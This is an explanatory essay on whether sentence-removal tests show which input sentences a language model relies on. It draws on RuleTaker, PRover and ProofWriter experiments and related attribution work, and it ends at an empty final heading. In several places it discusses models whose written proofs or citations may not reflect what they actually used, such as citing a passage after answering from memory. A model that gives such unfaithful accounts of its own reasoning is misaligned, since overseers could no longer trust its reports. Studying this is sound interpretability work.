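# Do sentence-removal tests show which input sentences a model relies on?

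## What a removal test is and what it is meant to find

A removal test deletes one sentence from the text that a language model receives with a question, asks the question again, and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the tester concludes that the model relied on the deleted sentence. Researchers also call this procedure leave-one-out, and they usually repeat it for every sentence of the input to map which ones mattered to the answer. The test is appealing largely because its hard version, which checks only whether the answer changes, needs no access to the inside of the model. The inside of a modern neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers that nobody can interpret just by reading them. Whether the map shows what the model relied on is disputed, and the disagreement is easiest to follow on reasoning puzzles small enough to solve by hand.

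### A theory about Bob

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, built five datasets of such puzzles, with 100,000 examples each. Every puzzle has a theory, which is a set of facts and if-then rules in plain English, and a statement that the model must judge true or false. The theory in their first example has fourteen sentences. Ten are facts about four people: Alan is blue, rough and young; Bob is big and round; Charlie is big, blue and green; Dave is green and rough. The other four are rules: big people are rough, anyone young and round is kind, anyone round and big is blue, and all rough people are green. The statement to judge is "Bob is green".

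The theory doesn't state that Bob is green, so the model can't look it up. But Bob is big, and big people are rough, so Bob is rough. Rough people are green, so Bob is green. This chain is a proof, in which each step applies a rule to facts that are stated in the theory or derived in an earlier step. The depth of a proof is the number of rules the reasoner has to apply one on top of another, which is two here. "Bob is big" has depth 0 because the theory states it. When a true statement has several proofs, Clark and colleagues use the shallowest. Their puzzles go up to depth 5.

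Two more statements come with the same theory, "Bob is kind" and "Dave is blue". Both are false under the puzzles' closed-world assumption, the convention that a statement counts as false if the theory contains no proof of it. Nothing in the theory rules out either statement. Bob is round and could also be young, which would make him kind, so a person who knew only this much about him would probably answer "can't tell". The convention is useful for removal tests because every statement still has a definite right answer after a sentence is removed. For example, removing the rule that makes rough people green makes "Bob is green" false. Without the convention, the statement would become unknown, and a model that can only answer "true" or "false" would have no correct answer to give.

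Clark and colleagues randomly generated each theory in formal logic, with 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules. A program derived everything that follows from the theory and recorded the proofs, and templates then turned the logic into English. So they knew the proofs of every true statement before they tested any model. Nobody has a complete list of the sentences that an answer depends on in a contract or a newspaper article, so nobody can check the results of a removal test on those texts against one.

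### The hard form and the soft form

In the hard form of the test, a sentence counts if the answer flips when the tester deletes it. Here is how that goes for "Bob is green" with a flawless reasoner in place of a neural network:

- Delete "Bob is big". All that remains about Bob is that he is round, and no rule leads anywhere from roundness alone. The answer flips to false.
- Delete "Big people are rough". Bob is still big and round, which makes him blue, but nothing makes him rough and so nothing makes him green. The answer flips.
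- Delete "All rough people are green". Bob gets as far as being rough and no further. The answer flips.
- Delete "Bob is round". Bob is no longer blue, but he is still big, rough and green. The answer stays true.

The other ten deletions concern Alan, Charlie, Dave, and the rules about kindness and blueness, and none of them affects whether Bob is green. In total, three of the fourteen deletions cause a flip. Clark and colleagues call the sentences removed in those three deletions critical, meaning they appear in every proof of the statement.

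The hard form is less informative when the right answer is false. "Bob is kind" is false because a fact is missing, and deleting sentences from a theory without negation cannot supply that fact. A perfect reasoner would answer "false" all fourteen times, and the map would be blank. Clark and colleagues therefore ran their test only on statements that have proofs.

A neural network also gives more than a bare verdict. The model that Clark and colleagues trained puts out a single number for each statement, and they read any number above zero as "true". A deletion can therefore pull the number a long way down without flipping the answer, and the hard form will register nothing. The soft form keeps this information. It gives each sentence *s* a score:

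score(*s*) = log p(answer given all sentences) − log p(answer given all sentences but *s*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "true" a probability of 0.98 on the full theory, 0.70 without "Bob is round" and 0.02 without "Bob is big". In natural logarithms, "Bob is round" scores about 0.34 and "Bob is big" about 3.9. The hard form would identify only "Bob is big". The soft score also shows that the model was somewhat less confident without "Bob is round", an irrelevant fact whose removal would not affect a flawless reasoner. A score is negative when the model becomes more confident without the sentence. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), which uses the same score, sets negative values to zero before comparing sentences.

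*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) gives a general version of the soft score, where the "answer" may be a response of any length. The soft score is better suited to long responses because a paragraph can come out worded differently after any small change to the input, which makes it unclear what would count as a flip. The soft score holds the original response fixed and measures how probable it remains, but the tester needs the model's probabilities as well as its text. Both forms also take a lot of computation, with one run for the full input and another for each deletion. The Bob example needs only fifteen runs, but for long documents the scoring can take far more computation than writing the response did. Scoring the parts of a prompt in this way is called context attribution, and leave-one-out remains a standard target there. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*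 (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) works on estimating all the leave-one-out values from fewer runs.

### Three senses of "relied on"

People who say that a model relied on a sentence can mean quite different things by it.

They may mean *logical need*, which is when the correct answer would change without the sentence. This is a property of the theory, and a person can establish it without running a model. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) uses a similar idea for puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver infers a language's rules from a few sentences with English translations and applies them to new sentences. An example sentence is load-bearing if at least one question becomes unanswerable without it.

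Saying that a model relies on a sentence may mean that there is *counterfactual dependence*, where removing the sentence changes the model's answer. This concerns how the model behaves on two different inputs, and it doesn't matter whether either answer is right.

Or they may mean *use in the computation*, that is, the sentence contributed to how the model reached this answer on this input. This claim is only about what happened inside the model while it processed that one input.

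A theory of two sentences is enough to distinguish these. Suppose the theory is "Bob is big. Big people are rough." and the statement is "Bob is rough". We can then compare four very simple programs on the sentence "Bob is big".

| Program | Logical need | Counterfactual dependence | Use in the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for a proof; answers "false" if there is none | yes | yes | yes |
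| Searches for a proof; answers "true" even if there is none | yes | no | yes |
| Answers "true" without reading the theory | yes | no | no |
| Answers "true" if the theory has at least two sentences | yes | yes | only as a sentence to count |

Every row has the same entry in the column for logical need, because logical need depends only on the theory. The program that searches for a proof and then answers "true" regardless gives the same output as the program that reads nothing, on every possible input. No removal test could tell them apart, although the first uses "Bob is big" in its search and the second never reads it. The sentence-counting program flips its answer exactly where a sound reasoner does, although its answer doesn't depend on whether Bob is big. A longer theory would expose this, since if "Bob is round" is added, deleting "Bob is big" no longer flips the program's answer.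 This is a good reason to run removal tests on many theories of different sizes before drawing conclusions from the flips.

The two programs that always answer "true" illustrate a general problem. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that leave-one-out scores depend only on which outputs go with which inputs, whatever the procedure in between. Its example is a network that multiplies 2, 3 and 4. Whether the network multiplies 2 by 3 first or 3 by 4 first, the result is 24, and setting any one input to zero makes the result 0, so each input scores 24. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a rival method that traces the output backwards through the network, gives the three inputs 6, 6 and 12 under one order of multiplication and 12, 6 and 6 under the other. The paper counts the stability of leave-one-out as a merit, and for questions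 about behaviour it surely is. But a claim about use in the computation is about which procedure the network followed, and a score that is the same for every possible procedure can't show that.

A removal test measures counterfactual dependence directly, but it is disputed how much this shows about logical need or use in the computation. Inferring logical need requires the extra premise that the model answers correctly both with the sentence and without it. As for use, if the answer changes, the sentence made some difference to the output, even if only as something to count. If the answer stays the same, very little follows, because the model may have used the sentence but had another way to reach that answer, such as already knowing it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, address a version of this problem in systems that answer from retrieved documents and cite them.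 They call a citation correct if the cited passage supports the claim, and faithful only if the passage also influenced the claim. If a model answers from memory and then cites a passage that happens to agree, the citation is correct but not faithful.

### Where the test comes from

The reasoning behind removal tests is older than neural networks. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies it with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike except for one circumstance and attributes any difference in outcome to that circumstance. The paper puts 26 methods for explaining models into one framework, in which they differ in how they remove something, which model behaviour they examine, and how they summarise each part's influence. One of these methods, which blanks out parts of an image, dates from 2014.

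For neural models of text, this line of work starts with Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They erased single words and parts of the model's internal representation, and used both the soft and hard forms of the test. Their soft score was the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, whereas the later score is based on whatever the model responded. For the hard form, they looked for the smallest set of words whose removal flips the model's label. An exact search would have to try every combination of words, so they trained a second model to pick the words and tried it on hotel reviews. They also used negative scores, where removing a word makes the correct label more likely, to study the model's errors. For example, deleting "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" helped the model recognise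 praise.

Deleting a sentence and checking whether the answer changes tests whether the sentence is necessary. Keeping the sentence and deleting everything else tests whether it is sufficient. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) traces the two ideas through the philosophy of causation to J. L. Mackie in 1965 and David Lewis in 1973. "Bob is big" is necessary for "Bob is green" but not sufficient, because nothing follows from it without the rules. The three critical sentences together are sufficient. They form a minimal proof, a set of sentences from which the answer follows, but no longer follows if any one of them is removed. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022), Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues apply the same distinction to words within the sentence "I hate women". For a good hate speech detector, the word "women" should be necessary,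 since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but it should not be sufficient, since merely mentioning women is not hate speech either.

Balkır and colleagues also warn that cutting words out of a sentence often leaves it ungrammatical, so the model may be responding to the odd input rather than to the lost information. The rule puzzles mostly avoid this problem, because removing one sentence from a theory of fourteen leaves a grammatical theory of thirteen, much like others the model was trained on.

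### What should count as showing reliance

One view, which Clark and colleagues hold cautiously, is that flips reveal reliance. In their 2020 experiments, most flips came from removing critical sentences. They offer the resulting map as a possible first step towards explaining the model's answers, but leave open whether the model "reasons" at all. The strength of this view is that the tester intervenes and observes the result instead of trusting anyone's account, especially the model's.

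The rival view is that a model should produce its own proof along with its answer. A map of flips is an unordered list, so a reader who sees "Bob is big" and two rules still has to work out which rule comes first and how they fit together. A written proof gives the steps in order, and a program can check each of them, but the model may not have used those steps to reach its answer. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for the snippets of text that models offer in support of their answers, distinguishes plausible snippets, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which the model did rely on. It measures faithfulness by removal. One score is the drop in the answer's probability when the tester deletes the snippets, and another is the drop when the tester keeps only the snippets. A small drop in the second case means the snippets are enough.

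DeYoung and colleagues exempt from these tests models in which one part selects snippets of the text and another answers from them. They regard such a model as faithful by construction because the answering part receives only the snippets. That seems right about the answering part, but the selecting part processes the whole text, and how it chooses the snippets is as hidden as the workings of any other network.

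## The case for removal tests: deleting sentences from small rulebases

A model trained only to answer "true" or "false" gives no snippets or proof, so a tester has only its answers to work with. Clark and colleagues trained models of this kind, which they named RuleTakers, on their puzzles. Their removal experiment is probably the clearest evidence for the method, because they could check every flipped answer against the known proofs.

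### The experiment

Clark and colleagues started from RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model with about 355 million parameters that had already learned English from ordinary text. They trained it further on reading comprehension questions from exams, and then on the puzzles. Each training example contained a theory, a statement and the right answer, but never a proof. They kept a fifth of the examples for testing, and no theory appeared in both the training and test sets. A model trained on puzzles up to depth 5 answered 99.2% of the test questions correctly. Another model, trained only up to depth 3, got 97.6% of the depth-5 questions right, so some of what it learned carried over to longer proofs.

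They ran the removal test on the half of the depth-5 test set without negation, since with negation a deletion can make a false statement true. In that half, 5,904 questions had a provable statement. For each of these questions, they deleted each sentence of the theory in turn and asked the question again. With about 19 sentences per theory, this gave 113,978 probes, each with one sentence missing. The missing sentence was critical in 20,746 probes, about 3.5 per question, and they counted it as irrelevant in the other 93,232.

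| Sentence removed | Probes | Right answer afterwards | Model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 20,746 | false | 81.2% |
| Irrelevant | 93,232 | true | 99.6% |
| Any | 113,978 | depends on the sentence | 96.3% |

The overall figure of 96.3% is the least informative of the three. Most deletions are irrelevant, so a program that answered "true" to every probe would score 82% overall, getting every irrelevant deletion right and every critical one wrong. The RuleTaker model almost never changes its answer when an irrelevant sentence is deleted, but usually does when a critical one is deleted. This difference is the evidence in favour of the test.

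Of the critical probes, 197 come from questions the model had answered wrongly before any sentence was removed. In the remaining 20,549, the answer should have flipped from true to false, and it did in 16,654 (81%). In the other 3,895, the model still answered "true" to a statement that no longer had a proof. A formal theorem prover would have flipped every time, and Clark and colleagues claim only "moderate robustness" for their model here.

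### Scores for each question

Clark and colleagues also measured how well the flips for each question identified the critical sentences. Averaged over the questions, precision (the share of flip-causing sentences that are critical) was 98.7%, and recall (the share of critical sentences that cause a flip) was 86.9%. F1, which combines the two, was 92.4%.

The paper's introduction gives the F1 as 94%, and Clark and colleagues kept that figure in the version published at the IJCAI conference. The lower figure fits the rest of the data, because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and 2 × 98.7 × 86.9 / (98.7 + 86.9) comes to 92.4. Averaging the F1 scores of individual questions wouldn't explain the higher figure, because an average of harmonic means can't exceed the harmonic mean of the averages. The 94% is probably a slip or a leftover from an earlier draft.

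It may seem odd that recall is 86.9% when only 81% of the critical deletions caused a flip. The difference comes from the averaging. The 81% pools all the critical sentences, so a question with six of them counts six times as much as a question with one. The 86.9% gives every question the same weight. Suppose that one question has a single critical sentence, which the test finds, and another has six, of which it finds four. Pooled recall is then 5 out of 7, or 71%, but the average of 100% and 67% is 83%. In general, if *n* is the number of critical sentences for a question and *r* is its recall, then

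pooled recall = average recall + Cov(*n*, *r*) / average *n*

where Cov is the covariance, which is negative when *r* tends to be low where *n* is high. Pooled recall is lower than average recall here, so the model must have missed a larger share of the flips on questions with many critical sentences. These are mostly the questions with long proofs.

The missing flips are also concentrated in a minority of questions. Clark and colleagues report that the flips picked out exactly the critical sentences for over 70% of the questions, and *PRover* (2020), which repeated the test on a model that also produces proofs, puts the RuleTaker figure at 74.5%. If each critical deletion had an independent 19% chance of going unnoticed, all the critical sentences would be identified in about 53% of questions with three of them and about 43% of questions with four. The actual share is much higher. The 3,895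 missing flips all come from the remaining quarter of the questions, about 1,500, so on each of these the model kept answering "true" after an average of at least two and a half deletions that should have changed its answer.

### The lion and the squirrel

The paper prints one example of a perfect map and one of a poor map. In the first, the statement is "The lion visits the rabbit" and the theory has twenty sentences. The only proof uses four of them. The lion is red, and red things are young, so the lion is young. The lion is also cold, and anything cold and young visits the rabbit. The model's answer flipped when any one of these four sentences was deleted, but for none of the other sixteen deletions. One of the sixteen is "The lion sees the rabbit", which differs from the statement by a single word, so a model that just looked for similar wording would probably have been sensitive to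 its deletion.

The second example has eighteen sentences and the statement "The squirrel is green". The proof goes through the lion again:

1. The lion eats the squirrel, and whatever eats the squirrel is rough, so the lion is rough.
2. All rough things are young, so the lion is young.
3. The lion sees the squirrel. If something young sees the squirrel, the squirrel is green.

This question has five critical sentences: two facts about the lion and three rules. Only two of the five deletions caused a flip. A third flip came from deleting an irrelevant rule, "If something is green then it is big". Being green is that rule's condition, so the rule can't help to establish that anything is green. Precision for this question is 2/3, recall is 2/5 and F1 is 0.5.

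A model could also be right about the squirrel without needing the lion's whole proof. The theory includes the fact that the tiger is young, but the tiger doesn't see the squirrel. Suppose a model checks whether some animal sees the squirrel and whether some animal is young, but not whether they are the same animal. It would correctly answer "true" on the full theory. Its answer would flip when the tester deletes "The lion sees the squirrel" or the rule that makes the squirrel green. But its answer would wrongly stay the same after the other three critical deletions, because the tiger would still be young. This gives two flips and three misses, as in the paper, although other shortcuts could give the same count and this one doesn't explain the flip for the irrelevant rule.

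### Why the experiment speaks for the method

Clark and colleagues never trained the RuleTaker model on proofs, yet for about three questions in four, deleting sentences from the theory recovered exactly the sentences that every proof needs. A model that produces proofs might have learned to recite something proof-like as a separate skill. The removal test rules out that worry here because it uses only how the model's answers respond to changes in the theory.

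Removal testing also takes little compute on inputs of this size. Testing a theory of 19 sentences takes 20 runs, whereas trying every combination of sentences would take more than half a million.

Deleting whole sentences also mostly avoids the broken inputs that come from deleting single words, such as "This movie great", an example in *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024). A common workaround is to replace the deleted word with a neutral filler, but the filler may be just as unfamiliar to the model. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) recommends training the model on inputs with parts removed, and found that this made such inputs much less unfamiliar. Clark and colleagues got most of this benefit without this extra training, because their training theories varied so much in length that a theory with one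 sentence missing was not unusual. The model's predictions very rarely changed after irrelevant deletions, which supports this, since any disturbance from deletion itself should have appeared there too.

The puzzles also prevent the model from answering from general knowledge, since RoBERTa could not have learned in its earlier training whether Bob is green. Clark and colleagues give a few informal examples in which the model follows the theory even against common knowledge. When the theory says that metals conduct electricity, insulators don't, plastic is an insulator and nails are plastic, the model answers that a nail doesn't conduct. When they replace the sentence about plastic being an insulator with "Plastic is a metal", it answers that the nail does. These examples are anecdotal, but like the 113,978 probes, they suggest that the answers depend on what is in the theory.

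### What a flip shows, and a missing flip

All of these scores compare the sentences whose deletion changes the model's answer with the sentences the correct answer logically needs. A precision of 98.7% means that when the model's answer depended on a sentence, the correct answer nearly always did too. This is strong evidence against crude explanations of the model's success. For example, a model that relied on the number of sentences would treat all deletions alike, and the RuleTaker model doesn't. But no removal score can establish that the model applied the rules one after another, as in the written proof, and Clark and colleagues claim only that it reproduces the inputs and outputs of a formal reasoner.

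Missing flips are harder to interpret. Suppose the model outputs "true" for the full theory and still outputs "true" after a critical sentence is deleted. It may have used the sentence the first time, then made a reasoning error on the shorter theory by failing to detect the gap in the proof. In that case, the removal test has missed a sentence the model used. Alternatively, the original answer may have rested on something else that survived the deletion, like the young tiger in the squirrel example. The test has then correctly shown that the model didn't depend on the sentence, and the low recall reflects the model's behavior rather than a fault in the method. The published counts are the same in both cases. The soft form of the test might help a little, but Clark and colleagues report only the flips.

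*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives good reason to take the second possibility seriously. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, on similar puzzles, which they generated in two ways. For rules-first puzzles, they picked the facts and rules at random and then worked out which statements were true. For answers-first puzzles, they decided which statements should be true and then picked facts and rules to match. Both methods can produce any puzzle of the permitted size, but in different proportions. BERT trained on rules-first puzzles got 95.5% of new rules-first puzzles right at depth 6, the hardest level, but only 57.3% of answers-first puzzles at that depth. A model that had learned to reason should do about equally well on both. BERT was large enough for the task, since Zhang and colleagues set its parameters by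 hand so that it solved every puzzle up to depth 10.

They traced part of the failure to the number of rules. More rules make it more likely that a statement has a proof, and among their rules-first puzzles with 80 rules, 92.7% of the statements were true. So a model can do fairly well by favoring "true" when a puzzle has many rules. To check whether BERT did this, they built a set of puzzles in which the number of rules, up to 80, no longer predicted the answer. The original model's accuracy at depth 6 fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on this set. A model trained on the balanced puzzles did better than the original on the answers-first puzzles, scoring 68.1% rather than 57.3% at depth 6.

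A removal test can hardly detect this kind of shortcut. Deleting one rule out of 80 leaves 79, so a model biased towards "true" by the large number of rules will be almost as biased as before. No single deletion would flip the answer, and the tester would find no sentence that the answer depends on, even though it depends on the theory as a whole. This finding can't be carried straight over to the RuleTaker model, which is a different network trained on theories with at most nine rules. Its 16,654 correct flips also show that its answers depend on much more than length. But a general bias towards "true" could still decide the close cases, and the missing flips may be those cases.

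### Were "almost provable" statements rare in training?

A further explanation is conjecture, since nobody seems to have tested it directly on this model. Even if a theory with one sentence missing is an ordinary theory, its combination with the statement may not be ordinary. After a critical deletion, the statement is one sentence short of a proof, with the rest of the proof still in place. If such statements were rare in training, the model may have learned to answer "true" when most of a long proof is present. That rule would have worked well in training but would fail in exactly the cases that the removal test creates.

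Clark and colleagues' method of generating questions gives mixed support for this. Near misses of some sort were common in training, because they drew half of the unprovable statements (about a quarter of all questions, some in negated form) from the conclusions of rules whose conditions fail. But a rule can fail because almost everything it needs is missing, or because one fact is missing at the far end of a long chain, and only the second case resembles what a removal test produces. These deep near misses seem to have been scarce. Clark and colleagues trained one model only on questions it could answer by looking up a stated fact, and it learned to answer "false" to any fact the theory doesn't state. They explain that it scored only 11.2% at depth 5 because most questions deeper than 2 are about provable facts.

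The model missed relatively more flips on questions with many critical sentences. A weakness at long proofs doesn't explain much of this, because the model trained up to depth 5 got 99.8% of the depth-5 questions right when the theory was complete, slightly more than at depth 1. A tendency to answer "true" to anything that looks like a long proof would explain both the high accuracy on complete theories and the missed flips.

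More support comes from a failure that Clark and colleagues describe elsewhere in the paper. They wrote a small set of rules about an electric circuit and tested their models on it without further training. On the most complex version, the model trained up to depth 5 scored only 76.7%, while the one trained up to depth 1 scored 97.5%. Almost all the errors by models trained on deeper puzzles were on statements that are the conclusion of a rule whose conditions aren't met. The worst cases were rules whose conclusion is about something the conditions don't describe. For example, under one rule, a current runs through the circuit if the circuit is powered and complete and a wire is conducting. The conditions describe the circuit and the wire, but the conclusion is about the current. Clark and colleagues say that examples like this were very rare in the training data, which may be why the models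 got them wrong.

The squirrel example has the same form. Its final rule has conditions about whatever sees the squirrel and a conclusion about the squirrel. Once the tester deletes a critical fact about the lion, "The squirrel is green" becomes the conclusion of a rule whose conditions aren't met, as in the circuit failures. In the lion example, where the map was perfect, the final rule's conditions and conclusion are about the same animal. Two examples are far too few to establish a pattern, but anyone with the dataset could test it by sorting the missing flips by the form of the last rule.

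In *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers*, Gaskell, Miao and colleagues (2022) trained a second network to alter puzzles so that a RoBERTa-large model trained on the same dataset would answer wrongly. The network could delete sentences, negate the question, or replace a fact with a rule that leads to the same fact. After each change, a logic program worked out the correct answer to the altered puzzle, and the model was judged against that answer. The altered puzzles fooled the model 28.6% of the time. This rate fell to 10.0% when the network could not delete sentences, so deletion was among its most effective changes. The 28.6% isn't comparable with the 19% of flips that Clark and colleagues found missing, because the network could delete many sentences at once and was trained to cause errors.

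In one successful attack, the altered theory contains the rule "If Fiona is round and Charlie is furry then Dave is big", but it no longer states either condition, and neither can be derived. The model still answered that Dave is big. This mistake may owe as much to the unusual rule as to the missing facts. Clark and colleagues generated their rules so that the conclusion is always about someone or something that the conditions have already mentioned. Here Dave appears only in the conclusion, so the model had never trained on a rule of this form.

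Newer models also keep answering when they should notice that something is missing. *Load-Bearing Context* removes one example sentence that a linguistics puzzle's solution needs, so the model should abstain. How often the models abstained didn't correspond to how much damage the deletion had done, even for the model that abstained most. Those models never trained on RuleTaker's questions, so a gap in that training set can't fully explain why models answer from incomplete evidence.

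One could test the conjecture directly by adding theories that lack a critical sentence to the training data, with the right answers worked out again, and then repeating the removal experiment. Gaskell and colleagues did something close to this when they trained their model on the altered puzzles, and its performance improved, though their puzzles also contained the other kinds of change. If the retrained model flipped its answer in most of the cases where the original had failed to, the recall of 86.9% would partly reflect which questions the original had been trained on, and a tester could raise it without changing the method. But the retrained model would be a different model, so its flips would not show whether the original had used the lion's proof when it said that the squirrel was green.

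## The case for models that write out their own proofs

If a model wrote out the proof behind each answer, nobody would need to infer from a few flips whether it had used the lion's proof. *PRover*, by Saha, Ghosh and colleagues, describes the first model to produce proofs for Clark and colleagues' puzzles. It gives two reasons to prefer proofs to removal tests: removal tests don't work when the theory contains negation, and they show which sentences matter but not how they connect.

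On puzzles this small, the missing connections are often easy to restore. The three critical sentences for "Bob is green" fit together in only one way, which a short program could find. The connections matter more when the model has made a mistake. In the squirrel example, the flips picked out two critical sentences and one irrelevant rule, which don't form an argument, so a reader can't tell where the reasoning failed. In a written proof, a mistake at least appears on a particular line.

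### How PRover builds a proof

PRover starts from the same network as the RuleTaker model, RoBERTa-large, and reads the theory and the statement as one text. The network serves as an encoder: it turns each word into a vector (a list of numbers) that reflects the word's context, and it produces one further vector that summarizes the whole input. Three small classifiers, known as heads, work from these vectors:

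- The answer head takes the summary vector and gives a probability for "true" and one for "false". The RuleTaker model has the same head and no others.
- The node head averages the vectors of the words in each sentence, and gives each sentence a probability of belonging to the proof.
- The edge head looks at every ordered pair of sentences and gives the probability that the first feeds into the second. It receives both sentence vectors and the difference between them. The difference changes sign when the order is reversed, so the head can learn which way a connection runs.

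An extra node stands for anything that the proof takes to be false because the theory doesn't prove it.

For "Bob is green", the correct output has three nodes and two edges. One edge runs from "Bob is big" to "Big people are rough", and the other from that rule to "All rough people are green". The proof leaves out the intermediate conclusion that Bob is rough, so the reader has to infer it.

PRover's training data includes correct proofs, unlike the RuleTaker model's. Training minimizes the sum of the three heads' errors, so all three affect the encoder they share.

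The edge head scores each pair of sentences separately, and nothing guarantees that its favorite edges form a proof. A final optimization step deals with this. It takes the node head's choice of sentences as fixed and looks for the set of edges that maximizes

Σ [φ·e + (1 − φ)(1 − e)]

where the sum runs over all pairs, φ is the edge head's probability for a pair, and *e* is 1 if the proof includes that edge and 0 if it doesn't. An edge with a probability of 0.7 adds 0.7 to the total if it is in and 0.3 if it is out. Without any constraints, the best choice would simply be every edge above 0.5. The constraints rule out edges that lead into a fact, since a stated fact needs no support, and require the chosen sentences to form one connected piece.

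The optimizer checks that a proof is connected by treating its edges as pipes. If the proof has five sentences, five units of water enter at one of them, and each sentence can drain one unit. All the water drains only if the pipes reach every sentence. Without this requirement, only 57 of the proofs for about 20,000 test questions were disconnected, so it mattered little in practice.

Saha and colleagues count a proof as correct only if its sentences and edges exactly match a known proof. By this standard, PRover got 87.1% of proofs right on the test set with depths up to 5. Accuracy fell from 98.4% at depth 0 to 65.1% at depth 5. The standard is strict for long proofs, since the model found six of the seven edges on average at depth 5. When it chose the wrong sentences at that depth, it had only left out needed sentences in 42% of cases and only added extra ones in 25%.

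### What the comparison with RuleTaker measured

Saha and colleagues also compared the two models on finding critical sentences, using the part of the test set without negation.

| Model | Exact set found | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker | 74.5% | 98.7% | 86.9% | 92.4% |
| PRover | 78.1% | 98.7% | 87.2% | 92.6% |

Both rows of the table come from removal tests on the two models' answers. These tests didn't use PRover's node and edge heads, which produce its proofs. The narrow gap between the rows therefore doesn't show whether PRover's proofs find the critical sentences better than deletion does.

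The sentences whose removal flipped PRover's answer were exactly the critical ones on 3.6 percentage points more of the questions than for the RuleTaker model, or about 210 of the 5,904, but average recall rose by only 0.3 points. PRover seems to have fixed some of the milder failures and left the worse ones. The RuleTaker model missed an average of 13.1% of the critical sentences, nearly all of it from the 25.5% of questions where its set was wrong, so on those questions it missed roughly half of the critical sentences on average. The same calculation for PRover gives nearly 60%.

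Even this small improvement may not be due to the proofs. The RuleTaker model had extra training on exam questions before it saw any puzzles, and PRover didn't. Each row also appears to come from a single training run, and two runs of the same model can differ a little by chance.

A real comparison would use one model and check, for every question, where the sentences that PRover's node head selects differ from the sentences whose deletion flips its answer. The most informative cases would be those where the written proof includes a critical sentence but deleting it doesn't change the answer. No published study seems to have done this over a full test set, although Saha and colleagues had everything they needed to do it. PRover's reported node accuracy of 89.2% can't replace this comparison, because it covers the whole test set, including questions with negation and statements that have no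 proof.

*Interventional Grounding Audits* (Nakamura, 2026) describes a similar test that changes premises instead of deleting them. The study tested the language model GPT-4o on 50 small deduction puzzles with known proofs. It replaced a key word in one premise at a time with an invented word, then checked which of the model's written steps reached a different conclusion. In 30 cases, a step cited the changed premise but reached the same conclusion as before.

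However, the main version of the method puts the invented word into every premise where the old one appeared. If "Alex is a wumpus" and "Every wumpus is a tumpus" both change, "Alex is a tumpus" still follows, so a perfect reasoner wouldn't respond either. Every step that failed to respond to a premise it needed involved a premise like the one about Alex, so the 30 cases are poor evidence that the model cited premises it hadn't used.

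### ProofWriter's two forms

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, trained a model to write its proofs as text. They started from the largest version of T5, a text-to-text language model. This version has 11 billion parameters, about thirty times as many as PRover. They trained it in two forms.

The all-at-once form receives the theory and the statement and writes the answer and the whole proof in one go. In one example, the statement is "Charlie is quiet". According to the theory, Charlie is blue and big, anyone blue is kind, kind people are young, and anyone big and young is quiet. The model writes "True", then a compact code for the proof, and then the intermediate conclusions that Charlie is kind and young. Unlike PRover, it states these conclusions, so a reader can check each step separately.

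Tafjord and colleagues scored the all-at-once form on the same test questions as PRover. To keep the comparison fair, they ignored the intermediate conclusions.

| Depth | PRover: answers | PRover: answer and proof | ProofWriter: answers | ProofWriter: answer and proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98.4% | 100% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 99.0% | 93.1% | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 84.8% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
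| 3 | 99.1% | 80.5% | 98.5% | 94.4% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 72.4% | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 65.1% | 99.3% | 86.4% |
| All | 99.3% | 87.1% | 99.2% | 96.2% |

The answers are equally good, but ProofWriter's proofs are much better, which may be partly due to its size. In a separate test with training only up to depth 3, a version with 770 million parameters got 83.4% of proofs right, compared with 88.9% for the large version.

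Tafjord and colleagues trained the iterative form to take a theory and write one new conclusion that follows by a single rule, along with the sentences it follows from. A simple program adds the conclusion to the theory and runs the model again, repeating this until the model writes "None". The program then looks for the statement among everything the model has derived.

For the theory about Bob, a flawless model would derive five facts, in some order: Bob is rough, Charlie is rough, Bob is blue, Alan is green, and Bob is green. The sixth run would return "None". "Bob is green" is on the list, so the answer is true, and the program builds the proof by joining the step that made Bob rough to the step that made him green. "Bob is kind" isn't on the list, so the answer is false. There is no proof of that answer, so the reader has to trust that the model didn't miss any facts.

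The iterative form is slow because it derives everything it can before using the question. Each new conclusion also lengthens the theory, which can then exceed the model's input limit. However, the iterative form handles proofs longer than those in its training much better than the all-at-once form does. Tafjord and colleagues trained both forms on puzzles up to depth 3 and tested them at depth 5, using corrected versions of the datasets. The all-at-once form got 72.9% of the answers and 27.4% of the proofs right, while the iterative form got 98.9% and 87.8%. When the all-at-once form was trained on depth 5, it got slightly more proofs right than the iterative form, at 97.2% against 95.4% over all depths.

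The iterative form also did well on the electric circuit rules that had misled the RuleTaker model. On the most complex version, the all-at-once form got 83.3% of the answers right, while the iterative form got 97.1%, with a correct proof each time, without having trained on any circuits. The iterative form has to derive each condition before using it, so an almost complete proof is less likely to lead it to a wrong answer.

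### A correct proof and a faithful one

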